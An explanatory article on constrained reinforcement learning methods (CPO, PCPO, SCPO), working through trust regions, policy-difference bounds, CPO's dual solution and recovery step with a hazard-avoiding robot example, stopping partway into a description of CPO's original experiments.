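# State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization, CPO, PCPO and related on-policy methods for safe reinforcement learning

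## Constrained reinforcement learning and on-policy updates

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which must not exceed a set limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, described in the paper as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind to keep close to the limit at every stage of training. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) followed in 2020 and State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) in 2023. All three improve the agent's behaviour in small steps, each using only data the agent has just gathered with its current behaviour.

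The running example is a small wheeled robot that must cross a flat floor to reach a marked goal, with several circular hazard zones in between. The robot can drive through the zones, and often that is the shortest route, but every moment inside one adds to its cost.

### Rewards, returns and advantages

At each time step the robot is in a state s, which covers its position, its velocity and the layout of goal and hazards. It takes an action a, for instance a setting for its motors. A policy π is the rule that chooses the action; here it is a neural network that gives a probability π(a|s) for each action in each state. The action leads to a new state and yields a reward, say the distance gained towards the goal on that step. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards over an episode:

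J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives rewards less weight the later they come. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, so a reward 200 steps ahead still counted for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of that action. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard zone with the goal on the far side, and its expected return from there is 10. If steering into the zone first would raise that to 12, steering in has an advantage of +2. An action with a positive advantage is better than what the policy does on average in that state, and most of the methods below work by making such actions more likely.

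### Costs and limits

A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Adding costs and limits to it gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Each step now produces a cost C as well as a reward, and the cost return has the same form as the return:

J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …]

A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a preset limit. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. Values and advantages are defined for costs as they are for rewards. For example, steering into the zone has a positive cost advantage because its expected cost is higher than the policy's average.

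Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint and attribute the CMDP's popularity to the fact that cost and reward have the same mathematical form, so tools built for one work for the other.

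The limit applies to an average, though. Ignoring discounting, if each step in a hazard zone counts as 1 and d is 5, then nine episodes with no steps in the zone and one with 50 average exactly 5, which satisfies the constraint. *CAPSULE* (2026) criticizes both CPO and PCPO on this point, because violations can still occur when safety is constrained in expectation.

Another, older worry is that a constraint only protects against what its cost function measures. If the designer forgot to attach a cost to hitting people, the robot may hit people and still satisfy its constraints. Ray and colleagues grant that designers can get cost functions wrong, just as they get rewards wrong. They answer that people can teach cost functions through examples and judgements, as they do rewards, and they conjecture that a cost for hitting a human stays relevant whatever the robot's job is.

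### Why a penalty is a poor substitute

One simple approach is to multiply the cost by a fixed coefficient λ, subtract it from the reward, and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. With equal discounting, this amounts to maximising J(π) − λJ_C(π), which doesn't include the cost limit d. The designer therefore has to guess a λ that produces a cost near d, and Ray and colleagues point out that no formula gives the right λ for a desired safety level before training.

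Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalties on a task called Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running along a circle of radius 10, but incurs a cost on every step outside a strip that extends 3 units to either side of the centre. They trained it with penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50, applied to a version of the cost that also counted the predicted risk of leaving the strip. With a coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred massive costs. With 5, it kept its cost down but never learned to earn any reward. CPO was given the cost limit directly, and its cost settled near that limit.

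Testing three coefficients on one task does not prove that every fixed penalty fails there; a coefficient of 2 or 3 might have worked. But on some problems no coefficient works, and *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, double the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, which is well within the limit but has the worst possible objective value. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no value of c gives π/6. The ant's behaviour looks similarly all-or-nothing, though Achiam and colleagues' three settings are not enough to distinguish this kind of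 failure from coarse tuning.

Even when a good penalty coefficient exists, finding it takes repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an example in which at least half of a neural network's weights had to be zero, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven full runs. On a physical robot, the search would also be dangerous, because the robot would pass through the hazard zones in each run where the coefficient was too small. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, but object to using them for requirements that are not meant to be traded off.

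Even if a fixed penalty coefficient is tuned so that the best policy under the penalty avoids hazards, it does not limit the cost of the policies produced earlier in training. Lagrangian methods adjust the coefficient during training, which removes much of the guesswork, but they do not by themselves limit the cost of these intermediate policies.

### Checking a policy that nobody has run

An on-policy method works in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_k runs for a batch of steps (100,000 for the ant in the CPO experiments). The algorithm estimates advantages from the batch and changes the network's weights to produce π_{k+1}, which gathers the next batch.

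The batch gives a good estimate of J_C(π_k). But the condition that matters is J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d, and π_{k+1} has not run yet. An exact identity, which Achiam and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford, shows where the trouble lies. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′

Here A is the old policy's advantage, and d^π′ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. The same identity holds for cost. If π′ takes some action twice as often as π did, the algorithm can correct for this by counting each recorded instance of it twice. The change in states is harder to correct for, because reweighting can't supply data about states that π never visited. For example, a robot that has always passed to the left of a hazard zone has no data about the right-hand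 side.

The methods therefore approximate the new policy's return with a surrogate, computed by keeping the states that the old policy visited and changing only the action probabilities. For very small policy changes, the surrogate changes exactly as the true return does, but *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that this gives no guidance on how large a step to take.

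### The trust region

To limit a step one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. Comparing network weights is a bad idea, because a tiny change in some weights can transform behaviour while a large change in others does nothing. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the action probabilities directly. For two distributions p and q over actions,

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

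The KL divergence is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the old policy sends the robot left or right of a hazard zone with equal probability. A new policy that goes left 57 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.01 from the old one, and one that goes left 60 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.02. Swapping p and q generally changes the value. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first and Achiam and colleagues put the new one first, but for steps this small the two orders give nearly the same value.

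The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most δ. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm of Schulman and colleagues, picks the best policy in that set according to the surrogate:

maximise E[A(s,a)] over π, with s from d^π_k and a from π, subject to average D_KL ≤ δ

The CPO experiments used δ = 0.01, so a robot that chose either side with equal probability in every state could shift to a split of at most about 57–43 in one update.

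The theory behind TRPO supports a more cautious update, which subtracts from the surrogate a multiple of the largest KL divergence in any state. The multiple is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. At γ = 0.995 it is about 159,000 times ε, which would make the steps tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the largest divergence. They then replaced the largest divergence with the average, because a separate condition for every state is impractical. They report that the average version performs about as well as the stricter one, and that TRPO tends to improve steadily in practice despite its departures from the theory.

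Those results concern reward. Averaging over states is more worrying for safety, because a policy can change sharply in a few rarely visited states and still lie inside the trust region, and states at the edge of a hazard zone may be among them. The next section presents the policy-difference bound, which limits how much cost one update can add.

TRPO does not account for cost. CPO constrains the surrogate cost during the TRPO update, whereas PCPO takes a TRPO step and then projects the result back towards the feasible set. SCPO keeps CPO's general scheme but constrains the highest cost in an episode instead of the total.

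### Total cost and peak cost

SCPO's change matters because a limit on the total can hide a disaster. Let the robot's cost on each step be its depth inside a hazard zone, and compare two short episodes, without discounting:

| Episode | Cost at each step | Total | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skirts the edge | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Plunges in once | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both satisfy a cumulative constraint with a limit of 5. The plunge violates a state-wise constraint, which limits the cost at every step, if the limit w is 1. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many real requirements are state-wise. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only over a stable surface, and a single release in mid-air violates that requirement no matter how careful the other steps were.

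Their survey defines the state-wise constraint as a hard one, in which the cost C of every transition must be at most w. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, uses a weaker definition for SCPO, in which the expected cost at each step must be at most w. For example, if w is 1 and the third step has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 10 in the tenth, its average cost is 1, which satisfies the expected constraint but violates the hard one. To make the problem tractable, SCPO limits the expected maximum cost in an episode, using a construction called the Maximum Markov decision process.

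A policy that meets the expected limit at every step also meets a cumulative limit equal to the discounted sum of those limits, but the reverse does not generally hold. The two constraints are equivalent when costs are never negative and the limit is zero, because an expected total of zero then requires the cost to be zero at every step.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A constraint also doesn't specify when during training it must hold. The weakest guarantee is safety at convergence, which covers only the final policy. Methods that learn a penalty coefficient alongside the policy usually aim for this guarantee, and Achiam and colleagues stress that the intermediate policies may violate the constraint.

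Safety at every update requires each policy in the sequence π₀, π₁, π₂, … to be feasible. CPO aims for this, so the next policy's cost matters before it has been observed. Because feasibility limits only the average cost over episodes, a feasible policy can still produce an episode whose cost exceeds the limit.

Safety at every step is a far stronger requirement, since no action during training may exceed the cost limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as settings that call for it. An agent that starts without knowledge of its surroundings cannot meet this requirement, because a robot in that position learns that a patch of floor is dangerous by driving onto it. The SCPO paper by Zhao and colleagues accordingly treats hard state-wise safety during training as impossible without prior knowledge of how the system moves. Methods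 that do provide it either use outside knowledge, such as a known set of safe behaviours, or start from a safe policy and expand only where the data confirm that expansion is safe. The survey by Zhao and colleagues finds both approaches more conservative than methods that seek safety only at convergence. SCPO is not one of these methods, despite its name, because its guarantee concerns the expected peak cost of each updated policy.

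An experiment's metrics determine which of these claims it can test. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Such comparisons test safety only at convergence. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the cost rate, the average cost per environment step over all of training, because it includes harm done during learning. However, this average can stay below the limit even when some of the policies used in training far exceed it. For example, if 90 of 100 equally long rounds incur no cost and the other ten run at five times the limit, the average over training is half the limit.

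## Bounds on how much return and cost change in one update

CPO chooses each new policy before anyone has run it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al.) therefore bounds how far the new policy's return and cost can differ from estimates that use only the old policy's data. PCPO and SCPO rely on versions of the same bound.

### The exact difference between two policies

The argument starts from the identity in the previous section, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Let V be the old policy's value function, and let the new policy π′ run for an episode. At each step, take the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and subtract the value of the present state. Averaged over possible next states, this quantity is the old policy's advantage A(s,a). Now discount these quantities and add them up:

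Σ γᵗ[R_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] = Σ γᵗR_t − V(s₀)

Every value except V(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Averaged over episodes, the first term on the right is J(π′), and V(s₀) averages to J(π) because both policies start from the same distribution of states. The left side is a discounted sum of advantages in the states that π′ visits. Let d^π(s) = (1−γ)Σ γᵗP(s_t = s) be the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in state s. The average of the left side is then 1/(1−γ) times the average of A(s,a), with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′, and this gives the identity.

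### Old states in place of new ones

The surrogate can badly misestimate the change in cost because it averages over the states that the old policy visits. Suppose the old policy keeps the robot in an empty corridor beside a side room, and would incur no cost in the room if it got there. The new policy enters the room with probability 0.001 at each step in the corridor. It then stays there and chooses an action with a cost of 1 on every step. Entering the room has a cost advantage of zero, because the advantage is calculated as if the old policy chose every later action. The surrogate change in cost is therefore zero, but with γ = 0.99, the true cost return rises from 0 to about 9.

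To limit such errors, let g(s) be the average of A(s,a) over the new policy's actions in state s. The exact change averages g over the new policy's states, and the surrogate averages it over the old policy's states. The two averages can differ by at most the summed absolute difference between the two state distributions, multiplied by the largest absolute value of g:

ε = max over s of |E[A(s,a)]|, with a from π′

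This ε averages the advantage over π′'s actions before taking the maximum, whereas the ε in TRPO's penalty is the largest single advantage. A policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state, so ε is small if π′ stays close to π everywhere.

It remains to limit the difference between the state distributions. The total variation D_TV(s) = ½Σ|π′(a|s) − π(a|s)| measures how far the two policies differ in state s. For a robot that moves from a 50–50 choice to a 57–43 choice, it is 0.07. Achiam and colleagues prove that

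Σ|d^π′(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E[D_TV(s)], with s from d^π

The proofs of these bounds use matrix algebra, but a thought experiment gives the same result. Two copies of the robot run, one under each policy, with their random choices matched so that they agree as often as possible. In state s they disagree with probability D_TV(s). Until they first disagree, both copies pass through the same states, which are states the old policy visits, so the bound only needs an average of D_TV over those states. After that, their states may differ for the rest of the episode, which accounts for the factor 1/(1−γ).

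### Theorem 1 and its corollaries

Theorem 1 of the CPO paper is slightly more general, because any function f of the state can take the place of V. Let Δ = R + γf(s′) − f(s), and let ε_f be the largest absolute average of Δ over the new policy's actions in any state. With states and actions from the old policy, let L = E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1)·Δ]. Then J(π′) − J(π) lies within

L/(1−γ) ± 2γε_f/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(s)]

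If f were the new policy's own value function, ε_f would be zero and the bound would be exact, but nobody knows that function before running the policy. The corollaries use the old policy's value function instead. Corollary 1 limits how far the return can fall, and Corollary 2 limits how far the cost can rise:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a)] − 2γε/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(s)]

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · E[A_C(s,a)] + 2γε_C/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(s)]

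States come from d^π and actions from π′, and ε_C is defined like ε but with cost advantages. In the corridor, the surrogate term is 0, ε_C is 1 and the average total variation is 0.001. Corollary 2 therefore allows the cost to rise by up to 19.8, about twice the true rise.

Corollary 3 replaces total variation with the KL divergence that trust regions use. Pinsker's inequality gives D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2) in each state, and Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the square root:

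E[D_TV(s)] ≤ √(E[D_KL(s)]/2)

For the robot's shift from 50–50 to 57–43, Pinsker's inequality barely loosens the bound, giving 0.0701 instead of 0.07. Jensen's inequality can loosen it much more. If the policy changes only in states where the robot spends 1 per cent of its time, and the divergence there is 1, Corollary 3 gives 0.071, ten times what Pinsker's inequality alone would give.

Earlier bounds used the largest divergence in any state. The version given in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, has a penalty proportional to the square of the largest total variation. A batch of data can estimate an average but not a maximum over states that the robot may never have visited. CPO's bound uses the average divergence instead, but its ε is still a maximum over states. *Align and Filter* (2026) points out that ε is hard to evaluate, which makes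 the lower bound hard to optimise exactly.

### Two updates with different guarantees

The corollaries lead directly to an update that builds the worst case into the problem. Let D̄ be the average KL divergence from the current policy. The penalised update is:

maximise E[A(s,a)] − α√D̄ subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1−γ) + β√D̄ ≤ d

The coefficients α and β contain the constants from the bound. If they are large enough, the return never falls and the cost never exceeds d. The problem always has a solution if the first policy is feasible, because keeping π_k adds nothing to the surrogate cost and gives zero divergence.

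The drawback is that the steps are very small. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, β is about 1,400. If the current cost is 5 below the limit and the surrogate cost stays the same, √D̄ can be at most 5/1,400. D̄ is then at most 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the δ = 0.01 used in the CPO experiments. The update may even leave the policy unchanged. For small changes, the surrogate gain and √D̄ both grow in proportion to the step, so a large enough α outweighs any gain. The best choice is then π_k itself, which still satisfies the guarantee of non-decreasing return.

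CPO therefore drops the penalties and uses a trust region:

maximise E[A(s,a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1−γ) ≤ d and D̄ ≤ δ

The guarantees for this update, Propositions 1 and 2 in the CPO paper, are weaker:

J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)²

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1−γ)²

Under the trust-region update, the return may fall and the cost may exceed the limit, each by no more than a stated slack. This guarantee is weaker than the constraint satisfaction throughout training that Achiam and colleagues claim for CPO when they compare it with earlier work. Their closing discussion more accurately describes CPO as an approximation to the algorithm that has the stronger guarantee. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples. But Proposition 2 already assumes exact averages,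 so more data would not remove the slack.

### When the current policy is over the limit

Proposition 1 holds because the current policy lies in the trust region and has a surrogate gain of zero. The best policy in the region therefore has a surrogate gain of at least zero, and Corollaries 1 and 3 bound the remaining error. Achiam and colleagues prove this for the TRPO update, which has no cost constraint, and then state that CPO inherits the result.

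For CPO, the proof works only if π_k also meets the cost condition. Suppose J_C(π_k) is 15 and d is 10. Then π_k is not a candidate, and every candidate must cut the surrogate cost by at least 5. They may all lower the surrogate return, for instance because the robot must take a longer route around the hazards. If the best candidate lowers it by 2, the actual return may fall by as much as 2 plus the slack in Proposition 1.

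Proposition 2 requires only that the new policy meet the surrogate cost condition, so π_k need not be feasible. The new policy meets this condition whenever the update problem has a solution. If no policy in the trust region meets it, CPO takes a recovery step, an update that only lowers cost, and neither proposition applies.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a performance bound for a trust-region method when the current policy is infeasible. The bound includes a term that depends on the size of the violation. The derivation approximates this term to second order, so it applies only to small violations.

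### The bound in numbers

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the slack in Proposition 2 is about 1,400ε_C. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy can have a cost return above 100. Once ε_C exceeds about 0.07, the proposition therefore allows every possible cost, even with a limit of zero. The bound weakens quickly as γ approaches 1, and at the 0.995 of the CPO experiments the slack is already four times larger:

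| γ | Slack at δ = 0.01 | Highest possible cost return | ε_C above which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13ε_C | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400ε_C | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | 5,600ε_C | 200 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 141,000ε_C | 1,000 | 0.007 |

An ε_C of 0.07 is small. Suppose a robot at the edge of a hazard zone is equally likely to drive in or go round, and driving in has an expected cost 10 higher than going round. The two cost advantages are then +5 and −5. If an update shifts the probabilities to 57% and 43%, the average cost advantage becomes 0.7 in absolute value, ten times the threshold. The bound loosens by the same amount whether the robot learns to enter the zone or avoid it.

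A single state where the old and new policies differ greatly is enough to make the largest divergence large, however rarely the robot visits that state. The trust region limits only the average divergence, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no limit on the average guarantees a limit on the largest.

At these settings, the Kakade–Langford identity alone gives a tighter limit. By definition, the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions is at most ε_C in every state, so the cost return can rise by at most ε_C/(1−γ), or 100ε_C. The same argument limits a fall in return to 100ε, whether or not the current policy is feasible. The propositions' limit of 1,400ε is 14 times weaker because, at δ = 0.01, their formula allows the state distributions to differ by 14 in summed absolute difference, when the largest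 possible difference is 2. Proposition 1 improves on the identity only when δ is below about 0.00005, roughly 1/200 of the value in the experiments.

### What the bound is good for

The bound is informative when steps are small enough. In the corridor, where the average total variation was 0.001, it limited the rise in cost to 19.8, while the identity alone would have allowed 100. With ε fixed, reducing δ to a quarter of its value halves the slack, and doubling the horizon 1/(1−γ) roughly quadruples it.

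The bound also gives a reason for averaging the divergence over the old policy's states, which TRPO did only for practical reasons. Because the bound holds for costs as well as rewards, one trust region works for both.

The bound is of little use for choosing δ. To keep the possible excess cost below 1 with γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, or 20,000 times smaller than usual. Achiam and colleagues instead add a safety margin by constraining an inflated version of the cost. In their comparison, the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to satisfying the constraint even without the margin. The actual excess was far smaller than the bound allows, so the bound cannot explain CPO's good behaviour in those experiments.

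*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that the success of trust-region methods may come partly from tuning and implementation, because practical TRPO is designed to take the largest step that the trust region allows, whereas the theory favours the smallest. It finds no strong correspondence between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular relative of TRPO, clips the change in action probabilities, but the largest change during training can still far exceed the intended limit. This evidence concerns return, and a loose trust region may matter more when the policy must also stay within a cost limit.

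### Tighter and more general bounds

CPO's bound uses exact advantages, but in practice these algorithms estimate them. The usual tool is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up one-step prediction errors with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, trades bias against noise, and the CPO experiments set it to 0.95 for rewards. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, extend the bound to GAE as the basis for CUP, an algorithm that improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the feasible set. Their coefficient on total variation equals CPO's multiplied by

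(1−λ) · (γλ(|S|−1) + 1)

where |S| is the number of states. At λ = 0 the factor is 1, and they recover CPO's Corollary 1. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, it exceeds 1 once the problem has 22 states, and it keeps growing with each further state. A robot with a continuous position has infinitely many. CUP's bound brings the theory closer to what the algorithms compute, but it gives no usable limit for the tasks on which people run them.

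The first version of *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) claimed a bound whose penalty on total variation, at λ = 0, was smaller than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The corridor is a counterexample, since the claimed bound would limit the rise in cost there to about 0.2, but the true rise is 9. The later version's bound no longer has this advantage over CPO's.

In the corridor, the true rise in cost approaches half of what CPO's bound allows as the probability of turning into the room shrinks. Any valid bound that depends only on the surrogate, ε_C, γ and the average total variation can therefore be at most twice as tight. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a version for episodes of T steps, but its constant grows with the square of T, so replacing the discount with a fixed episode length does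 not help either.

Tighter bounds require more information about how the policies differ. Li and colleagues derive such bounds for language models, where each step adds one token (a word or part of a word) and the whole response earns a reward between 0 and 1. They cap each total variation at 1 and use the divergence accumulated over the whole response. For a response of T = 4,096 tokens and a largest divergence of 0.0001 at any token, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677. One of their bounds grows with T^1.5 and is 35 in this example. Another grows with T and is 8.2, or 4.1 if the total variation is known directly.

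A bound of 4.1 is still more than the highest possible reward, so the tighter bounds cannot prove that an update helps in this example. The bound of 8.2 would fall below 1 if both divergences were about nine times smaller. Li and colleagues consider the classical bound acceptable for control tasks of around 100 steps. This requires very small updates, because with 100 steps and a reward between 0 and 1, their formula gives 0.99 at a divergence of 0.0001 but 99 at 0.01. The ant in the CPO experiments ran for 500 steps per episode, with an average divergence of up to 0.01 per update.

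## Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)

The trust-region update of the previous section picks the best policy whose surrogate cost and average divergence stay within their limits. Searching every policy that a network with thousands of weights can represent would take too much computation. Achiam and colleagues therefore solve a simplified problem, which is accurate for small steps and has an exact solution when there is only one constraint. Each iteration of CPO gathers a batch of data, computes a few estimates from it, solves the simplified problem, and checks the answer before changing the policy.

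### From a batch of data to four estimates

Let θ_k be the weights of the current policy's network and x the change the update makes to them. CPO computes x from four quantities.

The violation c is J_C(π_k) − d. The algorithm estimates c by averaging the discounted costs of the episodes in the batch and subtracting the limit d. A negative c means that the policy's expected cost is below the limit.

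The reward gradient g points in the direction in which the surrogate return rises fastest. At the current policy, it is the average of A(s,a)·∇log π(a|s). The cost gradient b has the same form but uses cost advantages and is multiplied by 1/(1−γ), so that bᵀx is the predicted change in the cost return. The advantages come from two critic networks, which estimate the reward and cost value functions.

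The last quantity, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence, also known as the Fisher information matrix. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, so for small steps the divergence is approximately ½xᵀHx. The simplified problem is then:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The trust region is now an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions where a small change in the weights changes behaviour a lot, and the cost constraint is a flat boundary that may cut through it. The length of g doesn't affect the solution because the trust region already limits the step, but the length of b matters because the constraint depends on the size of bᵀx relative to c.

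H is too large to invert. The ant's policy network has 32 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and one output for each of eight motors. It has about 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries. But CPO needs only H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, which are the solutions u and w of Hu = g and Hw = b. The conjugate gradient method approximates each solution iteratively, and each iteration needs only the product of H with a single vector, which can be computed from the network's derivatives without constructing H. CPO needs two such solutions per update, while TRPO needs one. *CAPSULE* lists this computation among CPO's main drawbacks.

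### The dual and its closed-form solution

To solve the problem, CPO attaches a multiplier to each condition: ν for the cost constraint and λ for the trust region. For given multipliers, the best step is

x = (1/λ)·H⁻¹(g − νb)

The multiplier ν is an exchange rate between reward and cost, much like a penalty coefficient, and λ sets the length of the step. Finding the right values is the dual problem. With m constraints it has m + 1 unknowns, far fewer than the thousands of weights in the original. With one constraint, the answer depends only on c, δ and three numbers:

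q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b, s = bᵀH⁻¹b

Of the steps that change the predicted cost by −c, the one with the smallest xᵀHx is −(c/s)·H⁻¹b, for which xᵀHx = c²/s. The cost boundary therefore intersects the trust region exactly when c²/s ≤ 2δ.

- If c²/s > 2δ and c < 0, every step in the region meets the constraint. CPO takes the TRPO step, with ν = 0 and λ = √(q/2δ).
- If c²/s > 2δ and c > 0, no step in the region meets it, and CPO takes a recovery step.
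- Otherwise the boundary cuts the region. If the TRPO step meets the constraint, it is still the best choice. If not, the solution lies where the boundary meets the edge of the trust region, with λ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + λc)/s.

Achiam and colleagues handle the last case by computing one candidate λ with an active cost constraint and one without, then keeping the one with the better dual value, which leads to the same step. Their theorem defines the trust region as xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the ½, and the dual in their main text has λδ/2 where the simplified problem requires λδ. Implementing either formula unchanged would make the steps 29 per cent too short.

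### A policy with two weights

Suppose a policy has only two weights, H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.02. The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.2. Let g = (1, 0), so that only the first weight affects reward, and b = (0.6, 0.8), so that raising either weight raises cost. This gives q = 1, r = 0.6 and s = 1.

With c = −0.06, the policy is slightly below its cost limit. The TRPO step is (0.2, 0), which would add 0.12 to the cost and leave the policy 0.06 over the limit. The constrained solution has λ = √(0.64/0.0364) ≈ 4.19 and ν = 0.6 − 0.06 × 4.19 ≈ 0.35, which gives a step of about (0.189, −0.066). This step keeps 94 per cent of the TRPO step's reward gain. Lowering the second weight does not reduce the reward, and it offsets part of the cost added by raising the first.

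Other values of c lead to quite different steps:

| c | Situation | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Whole region meets the constraint | (0.2, 0) | +0.200 | −0.13 |
| −0.15 | Boundary cuts the region; TRPO step meets the constraint | (0.2, 0) | +0.200 | −0.03 |
| −0.06 | TRPO step breaks the constraint | (0.189, −0.066) | +0.189 | 0 |
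| 0.10 | Over the limit, but one step can return | (0.079, −0.184) | +0.079 | 0 |
| 0.19 | Over the limit, and one step can barely return | (−0.064, −0.189) | −0.064 | 0 |
| 0.25 | No step in the region can return | (−0.12, −0.16) | −0.120 | +0.05 |

At c = 0.10, the policy returns to its limit and still gains reward, so a policy over its limit does not always need a recovery step. At c = 0.19, returning to the limit requires a loss of reward.

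### The recovery step

When no step in the trust region can meet the constraint, CPO drops the reward from the problem and reduces cost as far as the region allows:

x = −√(2δ/s)·H⁻¹b

With c = 0.25, the recovery step is −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −0.16). The predicted cost falls by 0.2, which leaves a violation of 0.05 for the next iteration. Achiam and colleagues justify the formula as a limit of the ordinary CPO step. As c rises towards 0.2, the set of allowed steps shrinks to the single point (−0.12, −0.16), so the ordinary step approaches that point and the switch to recovery causes no sudden change of direction.

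The formula in the CPO paper covers only one constraint. If two constraints are violated and their gradients point in nearly opposite directions, a step that lowers one cost would raise the other, and the paper gives no rule for this case.

Ignoring reward during recovery can also reduce it, by 0.12 in the example. *ACPO* (2023), an algorithm for long-run average rewards and costs, derives the same formula by minimising the linearised cost within the trust region, but then adds the reward gradient to it. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the step that most reduces cost without lowering the predicted reward. In the example, that step is (0, −0.2), which loses no reward but leaves a violation of 0.09, almost twice CPO's. The method also continues recovery until the cost is below the limit by some margin, so that a few normal updates can follow before the next recovery.

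### The line search

The proposed step solves an approximate problem, so it may violate the original constraints. A backtracking line search shrinks the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, recalculated from the batch without the approximations, are both acceptable. In OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, CPO by default tries up to 15 step sizes, each 0.8 times the one before, so the smallest is about 4 per cent of the proposed step.

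Backtracking moves the new policy towards the old one, which helps only if the old one was within the limit. Halving the step (0.189, −0.066) leaves the predicted cost 0.03 below the limit. For c = 0.10, the full step was predicted to remove the violation, but halving it leaves the policy 0.05 over the limit.

After a recovery step, the search cannot require the policy to meet the cost limit, because the simplified problem has no solution. OmniSafe tests the change in cost instead of its level, and a recovery step can pass this test.

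### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task, Circle and Gather. In Circle, also used in the comparison with fixed penalties, the agent must run along a large circle without leaving a narrower strip. Each step outside the strip incurs a cost of 1, and no walls keep the agent inside. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

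They used three bodies: a point mass with two controls, the four-legged ant with eight, and a simple humanoid with ten. The humanoid did only the Circle task, which leaves five combinations. The settings differed a good deal between them:

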